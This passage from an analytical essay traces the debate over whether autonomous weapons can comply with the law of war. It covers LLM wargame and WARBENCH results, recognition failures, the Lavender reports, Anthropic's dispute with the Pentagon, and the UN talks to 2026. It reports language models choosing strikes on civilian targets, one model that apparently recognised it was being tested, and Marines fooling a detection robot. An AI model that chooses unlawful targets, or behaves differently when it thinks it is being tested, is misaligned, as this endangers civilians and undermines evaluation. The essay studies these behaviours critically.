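In each run, six countries made three choices in each of fourteen turns, for a total of 252. A player choosing at random would hit civilian targets about 42 times. The models did so far less often, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose one only about 1.4% of the time. But the menu stated what each target was, such as "refugee camp", so these choices were failures of restraint rather than misidentifications, and a lawful player would have made none of them.

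Strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on. The study used past attacks to estimate a death toll for each civilian or dual-use target, such as a bridge or a power station. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The study acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged this by offering so many strikes. All three models are also now old.

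Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models in *WARBENCH*. They turned 136 engagements from wars since 1945 into written scenarios, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models to act as the commander and draft a plan. Three language models marked the plans by majority vote, using checklists of legal requirements written by military lawyers. The compliance score is the share of occasions on which a plan respected a legal constraint that applied.

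| Model | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The last three are small models that can run on a laptop, and so perhaps on a vehicle that has lost its radio link. Compressing them to run faster made them worse. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 31.0% to 7.5% at the strongest compression, and even then it usually took longer than the five seconds that Li and colleagues allowed for a tactical decision. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points among the five models that could do so.

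Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%, and restricted weapons 11%. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning their legal protection. The large ones mostly failed in subtler cases, for example by misjudging proportionality. But the experts in Statman and colleagues' experiment could not agree on how much civilian harm is excessive, so other lawyers might have judged the plans differently on disproportionate force, the largest category.

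There are other reasons not to rely on small differences between the scores. The three judges, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, were also among the models tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, each agreed with human experts between 85% and 93% of the time, so a gap of three or four points between two models means little. The big commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, which may have removed some hard cases from their results. None of these problems accounts for the gap between 92% and 31%.

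Li and colleagues also removed parts of the scenario, or replaced them with contradictory reports, and scored the military quality of the models' plans. Claude's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40% of the information missing, and to 0.48 with 40% of it contradicted. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other instead of becoming more cautious. The score doesn't measure legality, but a commander who did this with reports about who is in a building would be neglecting the duty to verify targets.

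Both tests concern planners, and their results don't carry over to weapons. A written scenario states that there is a hospital, whereas a munition has to detect it from an image, perhaps through smoke. Most autonomous weapons probably contain no language model. A model might also behave differently if it identifies the scenario as a likely test, as the models in Chupilkin's experiment did. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply the rules to a description, but not that the description would be right. That ability is some evidence against the claim that no machine could ever apply the rules.

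### Recognition under changed conditions

Less is publicly known about how well military software recognises real targets, but one American example suggests why laboratory figures can mislead. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force told the news site Defense One that an experimental program for detecting missiles did well on pictures taken at a slant. On pictures from a different sensor, taken from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence score was still about 90%.

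Arkin's governor would not stop a program like this. If the minimum certainty were 85%, the governor would allow the attacks, although three in four identifications were wrong. Raising the minimum doesn't solve the problem when the program's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Somebody first has to check, in the conditions where the weapon will operate, that identifications rated "90% certain" are right nine times in ten.

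Cruder tricks than engineers expect can fool a machine. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes a test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Marines spent several days walking around a robot so that its software could learn to detect people. Then eight of them tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, one dressed up as a fir tree, and two hid under a cardboard box, where a human sentry would have noticed them giggling.

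Both examples are small and several years old, and current software may well do better. They support only the conclusion that success under one set of conditions is weak evidence of success under another. Anyone who fields a weapon such as the V2U would have to repeat the tests after every change of season, sensor or enemy tactic.

### What the battlefield shows

Drones in Ukraine provide the best evidence that automatic guidance works. With many of them, a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is a big military gain, and it may protect bystanders from drones that lose control and crash. But the pilot chose the target, so the figure doesn't measure how well a machine can tell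 a soldier from a civilian.

The V2U would be a better test because it appears to choose its own targets. But nobody has published the data needed to compare it with piloted drones: how many V2Us flew, what they hit, what they passed over without attacking, and how many civilians piloted drones killed in similar places.

The best-known case in Gaza involves software that advised people. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which rated how likely it was that a person belonged to an armed group and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army had checked a sample and found the system right about 90% of the time. Some said they spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that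 the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using a system that identifies militants and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

If the officers are right, Lavender wrongly marked 10% of 37,000 people, or 3,700. But they also said that, early in the war, commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. In ten strikes at that limit, the software would wrongly choose about one target, while the commanders' policy would permit 150 to 200 civilian deaths. Better software would have reduced the number of wrongly chosen targets, but not the number of civilian deaths the policy permitted.

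The twenty seconds also matter because an officer who checks little more than the target's sex will approve most of the machine's mistakes. Sharkey told the ICRC meeting that a program could acceptably propose a target for a person to approve only if the person had enough time to deliberate. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, but its reported use shows that requiring human approval may add little scrutiny. It doesn't show how often officers working under the same limits without the software would have chosen the wrong person.

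By March 2026 armed forces had also used AI-assisted weapons in Sudan, Iran and the Gulf. A civilian death in one of these wars could result from a mistaken identification by software, an old map, an officer's approval, or a deliberate decision to accept the harm. The damage may look the same in each case, so investigators need records of what the software recommended and how people acted on it. Those records usually stay secret.

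### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude has the highest score in *WARBENCH*, sought assurances from the Pentagon that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave reliability as the main reason for the restriction on weapons. He said that today's leading models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that supplying them for this purpose would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not call such weapons wrong in principle, and thought that they might prove important for national defence.

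This is a claim about capability that holds only for a limited time, similar to what Sharkey told delegates in 2014. It deserves some weight because Anthropic knows its models well and gave up business by making it. But the company also had its reputation to protect, and it did not publish how often Claude misidentifies targets. The score of 92% fits either view, because it is high for a machine but means that the model broke the law on about one occasion in twelve.

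The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and in October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That argument concerns who controls the software and does not address how often the software would pick the wrong target.

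### The missing comparison

No public study appears to compare the error rates of people and machines under similar conditions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* says that it offers no baseline for acceptable behaviour and recommends comparing human and machine targeting decisions. *WARBENCH* reports no scores for officers. The nearest attempt may be *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how national security experts and language models handled an international crisis in a wargame. It did not measure how often either would shoot a civilian.

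We can't use the existing figures to compare people with machines. Lavender's 10% comes from checking files on suspects, the Air Force's 25% from pictures of missiles, and Claude's 92% from written plans. The survey of American troops counted what soldiers admitted to doing. A gap between any two of these figures would reflect the difference between the tasks more than the difference between people and machines.

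A proper test would give soldiers and software the same scenes, sensors and time to decide, and would count both the civilians they select as targets and the fighters they miss. If soldiers wrongly selected 2% of civilians and the software 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 independent decisions about civilians from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Exercises with actors and unarmed drones could supply those decisions. Soldiers would also have to face something like the fear and exhaustion of combat, because Arkin's case depends on how badly people perform under those conditions, but no ethical experiment can fully reproduce them.

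## How did governments and armed forces answer, and why did the talks turn to human control?

Governments had to answer the critics without such a comparison. Most argued about what would follow if the critics were right, rather than trying to show that machines would obey the law of war. A government could believe that machines might never comply and still see no reason for a treaty.

### Four replies to "machines cannot comply"

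The most common reply was that existing law already covers the problem, because using a machine in a situation where it cannot obey the law of war is already unlawful. The United States, Britain, Russia and Israel all made this argument. Matthew Waxman, one of the lawyers on the 2014 panel, said in Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate* that many states thought existing law provided "a robust framework". According to a briefing by Article 36 (2015), Britain also promised that its weapons would always remain under human control, and said that it had no plans for fully autonomous ones and that new law was unnecessary. Britain had also told the 2014 meeting that the technology "is not there and may never be", so its opposition to a treaty did not depend on confidence in machines.

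Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014) reports that a few other delegates thought national legal reviews under Article 36 of the Protocol would be enough. This reply replaces the universal claim with a review of each weapon, and each state rejects the weapons that fail. Critics answered that having a state review its own weapons alone is a weak safeguard. They had a point, since states need not publish the results and an army that wants a weapon has an interest in passing it. This is a reason to distrust the reviewers, but it does not show that every weapon would fail an honest review.

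A third group said it was too early to tell. American officials called talk of a ban "premature" in 2014. Stephen Townley, who led their delegation, complained that the subject still made people think of a humanoid machine hunting for targets in a city. Russia pointed to the lack of working samples, and India also considered a treaty premature, although an Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the GGE in its first two years. Uncertainty about whether the machines will fail also counts against the American suggestion, in 2018, that they will spare civilians. Egypt's delegate, Walid Abdelnasser, drew the opposite conclusion from the uncertainty, saying that experience favoured banning a harmful weapon before anyone deployed it.

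The remaining governments wanted a ban or at least a treaty. Pakistan called for prohibition because the weapons "cannot be programmed to comply" with the law. Austria, Brazil and Chile instead proposed in August 2018 to negotiate a treaty ensuring meaningful human control over the selection and attack of targets. Their proposal would make sense even if machines became excellent at both tasks. China announced support for a ban in 2018, but only on use, and it defined the weapons very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon had to be impossible to switch off and had to kill indiscriminately. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues call the criteria "technologically and logically implausible" in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). Such a weapon could not comply with the law, but armies are unlikely to want one.

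### What the Pentagon promised

By the time the talks began, the United States had become the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. A working group had prepared the directive beforehand, so it can hardly have been a reply.

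The directive's most quoted sentence requires that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each target. In its August 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction, the United States said the directive deliberately permits weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting, and called "appropriate" a flexible term. For the Phalanx gun, less human involvement may be more appropriate, because it hits incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The United States therefore promised some human judgement without setting a minimum amount.

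The US Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. They must verify, for example, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else break off the attack or ask an operator. Testers must try it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised guns that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. That exemption covers only defence against objects. The directive does not forbid weapons that select people as targets, but they need the officials' approval.

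The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 waiver clause expressly excepted the legal review. The 2023 clause omits that exception, though another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version explains what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. It also doubted that the senior review did much. A Pentagon spokesperson had said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, and in 2023 an official declined to comment on individual systems. Both criticisms are fair, but Human Rights Watch was mistaken when it feared that the 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement" covered only attacks on the wrong target. The definition also covers unacceptable collateral damage, in a clause that Human Rights Watch left out of its quotation.

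The directive treats failure as a risk that testing can reduce to an acceptable level, and takes no position on whether machines can obey the law. The 2023 version adds that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". To the Pentagon, then, testing might show that one weapon cannot comply with the law in one role, but that would not be a reason to rule out a whole class of weapons.

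### A better machine, and a law that already exists

Opponents of a ban found two weaknesses in the critics' argument. The first was that it did not allow for machines improving. The United States wrote in 2018 that a weapon which would risk indiscriminate effects if built at that time might, with future technology, "prove more discriminating than existing alternatives". Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* reports that Paul Scharre made a related point at an event in Geneva that April. He said that in 2014 technical experts had not thought machines would be good at recognising objects, but that four years later such recognition was possible.

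Recognising an object is much easier than recognising a civilian, so Scharre's example does not refute Sharkey. But it does show that campaigners who said "cannot" had to explain, after each advance, why it didn't count. A statement organised by ICRAC and signed by 272 scientists and engineers from 37 countries had made a more careful claim. As quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Should machines be permitted to take a human life?* (2014), it cited "the absence of clear scientific evidence" that robot weapons had the necessary abilities or were likely to have them in the foreseeable future. That wording leaves it to the makers to produce the evidence, and the signatories don't have to retract it when cameras improve.

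The other weakness is logical. If a weapon cannot comply with the law of war, the law already forbids its use and a ban adds little. If it can comply, non-compliance is no reason to ban it. A government can make this objection without knowing whether the weapon can comply, which was probably part of the objection's appeal.

But the same argument would have counted against the ban on blinding lasers, which the CCW's parties adopted in 1995, since the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The treaty's full title refers to weapons "deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects", and its protocols exist largely to specify which weapons those are. Naming a weapon settles that question in advance for everyone, instead of leaving each army to answer it for itself.

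This defence of a ban works well for a weapon that breaks the rules in nearly every use, but badly for a category that includes the Phalanx. Campaigners needed a way to separate the weapons they opposed from those they could accept, preferably without having to predict what software would be able to do, and human control seemed to provide one.

### Control over what?

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group. Its commentary on British policy, *Killer Robots* (April 2013), placed the call for a ban within "a positive obligation in international law" to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Such an obligation would set a requirement for every attack, rather than only prohibit certain weapons. It would apply even if a machine could tell a civilian from a fighter.

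Thomas Nash, the group's director, gave delegates a legal reason in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* (Nash, 2014). He said that the law binds human commanders, who must judge the legality of attacks case by case, and that "it must always be a human to make these legal determinations". Nash kept the word "must", where Human Rights Watch had written "could not". Like the ICRC's rule against delegating such decisions to machines, his argument was about who holds the duty, so it did not depend on what the technology could do. Its weak point was that the Protocol doesn't define how specific the commander's judgement has to be.

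The idea of meaningful human control spread quickly. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows UN meetings, called it the "primary point of common ground" at the 2014 meeting. The chair's draft report, quoted in Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, recorded only that many speakers found the idea potentially useful and that others wanted further study.

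People also meant different things by human control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that many speakers dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether people had to control the weapon, its critical functions (finding, selecting and attacking targets) or each attack. A Harpy's crew chooses when and where to launch it and which radar signatures it will look for, so the crew arguably controls the attack. But the crew does not control the critical functions after launch, because the munition picks the radar. A government could therefore endorse human control for years without having to say whether a Harpy was acceptable.

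In April 2018 Human Rights Watch (2018) told the GGE that "virtually all states" wanted to maintain human control over the use of force. Most states used the phrase "human control", while a few spoke of intervention or judgement, and some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate". According to a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, Article 36 treated terms like "appropriate" human "judgement" as names for the same or a similar idea.

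The United States objected, arguing in an August 2018 paper that control and judgement do not always go together. An operator may control every function of a weapon yet exercise little judgement, approving its recommendations by reflex. Conversely, a US Air Force system takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot afterwards. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the system does what the pilot would want.

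Both examples are good, but the first doesn't count against Article 36, which had written in 2015 that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Article 36 and the United States agreed that a rubber stamp is worthless, but disagreed about whether the law should set a minimum. Article 36 wanted an explicit legal requirement for every individual attack. The United States answered that technology would soon make any such standard obsolete, and that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, it deleted several references to "control", and an official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgement.

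Britain ended up in between. Moyes (2020), in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response?*, found that Britain's refusal to accept new law obscured a lot of useful detail in its statements about how people should control weapons. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports that Britain's later defence AI strategy acknowledged that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. Campaigners welcomed this limit but complained that the government hadn't said where it lay.

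### What the experts' group agreed

In 2018 the GGE drew up ten possible guiding principles. It added an eleventh in 2019, on human-machine interaction, and the CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November. They state that the law of war applies fully and that humans stay responsible, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This claim is about who is responsible for a killing, so it would hold even if the machine were flawless.

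The principles contain neither the claim that machines cannot comply with the law nor the phrase "meaningful human control". One principle is that states should consider how the technology might help to uphold the law, which is closer to Arkin's position than to Sharkey's. Another is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the weapons. This made it harder to object that the weapons lack compassion, since people do not expect compassion from a tool.

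The GGE's reports show what happened to the impossibility claim over these years. The wording comes from Digital Watch, except for the sentence on accountability.

| Year | What the GGE agreed | The claim that machines cannot comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The law of war applies fully to all weapons | Absent |
| 2018 | Ten possible principles, but no choice between a treaty, a declaration, more discussion and no new measures | Dropped, except that machines cannot bear accountability |
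| 2019 | "Human judgement is essential" to ensure lawful use; nobody may use a weapon "incapable of being used" lawfully | Softened into a condition and a statement about people |
| 2021 | No agreed conclusions | Absent |
| 2022 | People who plan and conduct attacks must comply with the law | Absent |
| 2023 | Limits on targets, duration and scope; no deployment of a weapon that cannot comply | A condition, with practical limits beside it |

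The 2019 report comes closest to the critics' position. If human judgement is essential to lawful use, a machine acting alone presumably can't meet the requirement. But "judgement" was the American term, and the sentence doesn't specify how much judgement is needed or when. For example, a planner who programs a weapon in March for an attack in May has exercised some judgement.

Consensus drafting let Pakistan and the United States accept the same sentence about weapons "incapable of being used" lawfully without either changing its position. The sentence is conditional, and the delegates never agreed which weapons met the condition. Pakistan could therefore read it as covering every autonomous weapon, and the United States could read it as covering none of its own.

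### Advice to put dignity first

In 2019 Rosert and Sauer, two German political scientists who wanted a ban, warned in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the best-known argument for one, that machines cannot reliably recognise civilians, might not always hold. They agree that no existing or foreseeable machine can do so, whether it runs on written rules or on machine learning. But they think campaigners took the argument over from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, where it fitted better because nobody expects a landmine to learn to recognise a child. They consider it "unlikely but not impossible" that software will learn to recognise civilians.

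They also had a moral worry that condemning a weapon because it can't spare civilians suggests that using it to kill soldiers is acceptable. They expected the argument to lead only to restrictions, such as confining the weapons to the high seas, when the aim was a comprehensive ban. So they recommended starting from human dignity and insisting that only people should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield.

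Defenders of the dignity argument answer the complaint that nobody has defined dignity by pointing out that "civilian" and "proportionality" are vague too, and the law relies on both. Critics also object that a soldier's death is the same whoever decided on it. Defenders reply that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society which leaves killing to machines stops feeling its moral weight. They add that if the CCW is the wrong place to discuss dignity, the talks may well move elsewhere. Their answer about vagueness is only half convincing. A vague idea can work in law once states have accepted it, but the states that make these weapons had not accepted this one.

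A year later Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaign with the successful ones against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Those campaigns could say simply that blinding is cruel and that mines maim civilians, and they concerned recognisable objects that cause a characteristic injury. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often without changing how it looks, and it causes no characteristic injury. Influential states also led the earlier campaigns, Sweden on lasers and Canada on mines. In 2020 thirty CCW parties supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and Austria was the only EU member among them. Germany did not support one, although its coalition agreements had called for a ban since 2013. Neither did France, although its president had told a magazine that he was "dead against" the weapons.

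Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners base their arguments on human dignity and ask for a legal duty of human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They also recommended pressing the CCW to decide by majority, since its consensus rule is a tradition that the treaty does not require.

Rosert and Sauer's diagnosis of the legal argument seems right, but their history is a little hard on the campaign. They cite the opening of ICRAC's Berlin Statement, which mentions dangers to civilians, as evidence that those dangers were the main theme from the start. But ICRAC's central idea, according to Gubrud, was that machines shall not decide to kill. Article 36 had also asked for a positive obligation since 2013, and Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that the campaign had included one in its treaty proposal by 2019.

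Amanda Sharkey (2018), a researcher at Sheffield, had already examined the dignity argument and reached a different conclusion. She accepted that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but pointed out that other weapons do too, and advised critics to use several kinds of objection rather than depend on this one. She also conceded that an appeal to dignity has "campaigning advantages" because people respond to it viscerally, and Rosert and Sauer quote this concession to support their own case. They too favour using every valid argument, so they and Sharkey disagree mostly about which should come first.

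The duty of human control has fared much better than the rest of this advice. Some CCW parties had taken up the dignity argument by 2018, according to a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog (2018), but the word "dignity" appears in none of the eleven principles. The CCW also still decides by consensus.

### Two tiers

In May 2021 the ICRC, which had long avoided asking for new law, recommended binding rules. It said states should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting targets to those that are military by nature, restricting the time, area and scale of use, allowing use only where no civilians are present, and requiring human supervision with the ability to step in.

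The ICRC's position does not depend on the claim that machines can never comply. The ban on unpredictable weapons rests on a claim about capability, so it would no longer cover a weapon that became predictable. The ban on attacking people rests largely on ethics, but also on concern for civilians and soldiers hors de combat, so better recognition alone would not be enough to lift it. The Phalanx would remain legal under both bans. The ICRC had thus answered both of the opponents' points, though its ethical argument persuades only those who share its premise.

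Banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others became known as the two-tier approach. By 2023, Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries that wanted a treaty combining prohibitions and restrictions. But proposals under this label differ widely in what they would ban. Human Rights Watch would prohibit weapons that by their nature work without meaningful human control, and weapons that target people. In 2022, France, Germany and several other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. In 2023, the United States and some of its allies offered draft articles whose prohibitions followed existing law.

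The American version is circular, as the argument was at the start, because it prohibits weapons that cannot comply with the law, and the law already prohibited using them. It would still have some value as a common statement. The Europeans' version prohibits more on paper, but few armies want a weapon outside their own chain of command anyway. Only the ICRC and Human Rights Watch versions would clearly forbid something an army might otherwise buy, such as an accurate drone that hunts enemy infantry.

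### The Review Conference of 2021

The CCW holds a Review Conference about every five years, and campaigners hoped that the sixth, in December 2021, would open negotiations on a treaty. The Japan Times reported that it ended "without progress", and the parties agreed to little more than further meetings.

The newspaper blamed Japan, the United States and "other countries". Russia and India did not want a treaty either. The parties did not vote, so there is no tally of who else opposed it. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which, according to Human Rights Watch, won little support. So each side could block the other's plan, and the result suited those who preferred no new rules.

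Japan is on the list even though in 2014 it had doubted that the weapons could comply with the law. Cuba, Ecuador and Egypt had wanted a ban without claiming that compliance was impossible. A government's view on compliance was therefore a poor guide to how it would act in the talks.

### Argument, interest and the veto

The talks may have turned to human control because the critics' technical claim was vulnerable, armed forces wanted the weapons, and the CCW could adopt only what everybody accepted.

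Article 36 published the idea of human control in April 2013, for legal and moral reasons. That was the month of the Heyns report and a year before the first CCW meeting. Technical progress cannot explain the idea's origin, because machines were still poor at recognising objects outdoors, but it helps to explain why others moved towards the idea. Rosert and Sauer say outright that they want an argument that would hold even if the software improved, and Scharre's remark shows that by 2018 delegates were hearing that it had.

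Military interest best explains why the control that states endorsed remained so vague. Human Rights Watch lists the United States, China, Russia, Israel, India and Britain among the countries investing heavily in autonomous weapons. Hepworth and colleagues, who write about military robots from Australia, think meaningful human control assumes "a micro-management approach" and limits what autonomous machines could do. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which a commander states the aim and the limits and the machine works out the rest, as a trusted subordinate would. The proposal is coherent, but an officer trusts subordinates because they can tell when an order no longer fits the situation, and Suchman and Sharkey had already doubted whether a machine can do that.

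The consensus rule ensured that this interest prevailed in Geneva, but it probably did not remove the impossibility claim by itself. A joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC in October 2023 provides a rough test, because they needed no government's permission to issue it. They could have said that machines are unable to obey the law. Instead, as quoted in the journal Ethik und Militär, they called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross" and asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

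In December the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, tabled by Austria, with 152 votes in favour. Russia and India voted against it but had no veto, because the Assembly decides by vote. The resolution affirms that international law applies to the weapons and mentions serious challenges and concerns, but it does not include the claim that machines cannot comply with that law. The sponsors had some reason to be cautious, since they wanted a large majority and the United States voted with them. Still, they were free to include the claim, and its omission suggests that by then many of the weapons' opponents no longer thought they needed it.

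## How much of these claims is left in the UN texts of 2024 to 2026?

After 2023, delegates in Geneva still wrote "cannot" into their drafts, but no longer about machines in general. From 2024 the GGE on LAWS worked on a "rolling text", a draft of elements for a future instrument that its chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds. The version of 18 December 2025, which the group had provisionally accepted, has several clauses about weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, but none of them identifies such a weapon.

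### A duty that names no weapon

Under one paragraph, states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL". Like the similar sentence of 2019, this is only a condition and doesn't imply that any such weapon exists. Pakistan and the United States could therefore both accept it, as they could the 2019 sentence.

The test is also easy to pass, because a weapon "cannot be used" lawfully only if it has no lawful use anywhere. The paragraph would not cover software that classifies every adult in a town as a fighter if an army could use the same software lawfully in an empty desert.

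Still, the paragraph would add to existing law, because the legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not oblige a state to get rid of a weapon that fails it. The draft would extend the prohibition from use to ownership. States could keep such weapons only for training and for developing countermeasures, in the smallest quantity necessary, and would have to destroy them afterwards. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines has a similar exception, but those mines are easy to identify. Under the draft, each state would decide in its own legal review whether a weapon belonged to the prohibited class, and states would only be encouraged to exchange their review practices.

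Another, more demanding paragraph prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances of its use. Because the test depends on those circumstances, a weapon could pass it at sea and fail it in a town. The test also depends on what people can foresee. If officers who launch a V2U over a town have no idea how many civilians it will hit, the paragraph forbids the launch, however capable the software is. Test data could show whether the officers' forecast was accurate, so the paragraph turns a testable claim about capability into a rule. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists this prohibition among the provisions that states must keep.

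### Human control and predictable machines

The statement in the December draft closest to the critics' old claim is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with the law. This implies that nobody can be sure a machine will comply without any human judgement and control, which critics could count as a concession. But "context-appropriate" doesn't specify how much is needed, and the draft doesn't rule out people exercising all of it before launch.

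Under the measures that follow, states "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and keep the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for instance by learning during it. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time or build it to disable itself. A person should assess the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". These measures address weaknesses that critics had pointed out, without treating them as incurable.

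The December draft no longer said that a weapon should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Roughly, this means that its users should know how it will behave, it should behave that way consistently, and investigators should be able to reconstruct what it did and why. Stop Killer Robots asked the chair to restore the language, arguing that nobody can adequately understand a weapon's effects without these qualities. According to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Belgium told the group in March 2026 that military commanders "demand systems that provide predictable and controllable effects" because they will have to answer for what goes wrong.

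By the summer the requirements were back. The ICRC's paper cites them as paragraph 39(c) of the draft report, which the chair, In den Bosch, had first circulated in July. According to another UN transcript, he told delegates that the terms were "problematic for some delegations" but that others thought them "a crucial condition for the lawful use" of the weapons. He asked for compromise wording instead of an argument about deleting them.

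According to a UN transcript, one delegation welcomed the return of these words and also wanted the weapons tested under conditions like those of combat, citing "the cognitive limitations of systems" and possible algorithmic bias. Sharkey had started from much the same premise in 2014 but concluded that nobody should field the weapons.

### The last day of the experts' group

The GGE's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Some delegates had feared that it would end with heavy cuts to the text. In March, Pakistan's delegate recalled the chair asking everyone "Can you live with it?" at one or two in the morning in 2023. By the end of that night, he said, "we ended up deleting almost everything from the report". Belgium's delegate also warned against a spree of deletion by consensus.

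More of the text survived this time, but The Washington Post reported on 26 September that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of key safeguards, as summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). A longer summary in Ukrainian, InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), describes about fifteen hours of edits in a closed session, without cameras or campaigners. The two countries had about ten lawyers each, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

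The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria had already confirmed the outline of its account in public. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference the week after the session that the outcome was "quite below our expectations", with "important paragraphs deleted" and fundamental changes that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had made at the last minute.

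The table compares the December draft with what In den Bosch, Austria's fellow delegates and the press accounts indicate about the adopted report.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "control and human judgement" |
| Understanding the weapon's effects | States should ensure it | Kept |
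| Predictability and reliability | Absent, then restored by the summer | Deleted |
| Ethical considerations | "due regard" | Deleted |
| Accountability | Nobody can transfer it to machines | Measures on accountability kept |

The press summaries also list a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. It is unclear what this means, because a rule that someone must check every target just before every strike would outlaw all the weapons the report defines as autonomous, which engage targets without human intervention. Delegates are unlikely to have kept such a rule in a text meant to regulate those weapons. The newspaper may have meant something like the weaker clause in the December draft, under which a person assesses the legal obligations that arise from the way a weapon selects targets.

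Deleting "predictable" and "reliable" did more to remove what was left of the critics' technical case, because a tester could have used those words to fail a weapon. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects, but understanding is a weaker standard. A commander may understand that half the people a weapon flags in a certain town are civilians. A reliability requirement would count against that weapon, whereas a requirement to understand it only ensures that the commander knows. An attack with it there would still be unlawful under the rule on distinction, but the deletion removed a standard that the weapon would have had to meet before anyone planned the attack.

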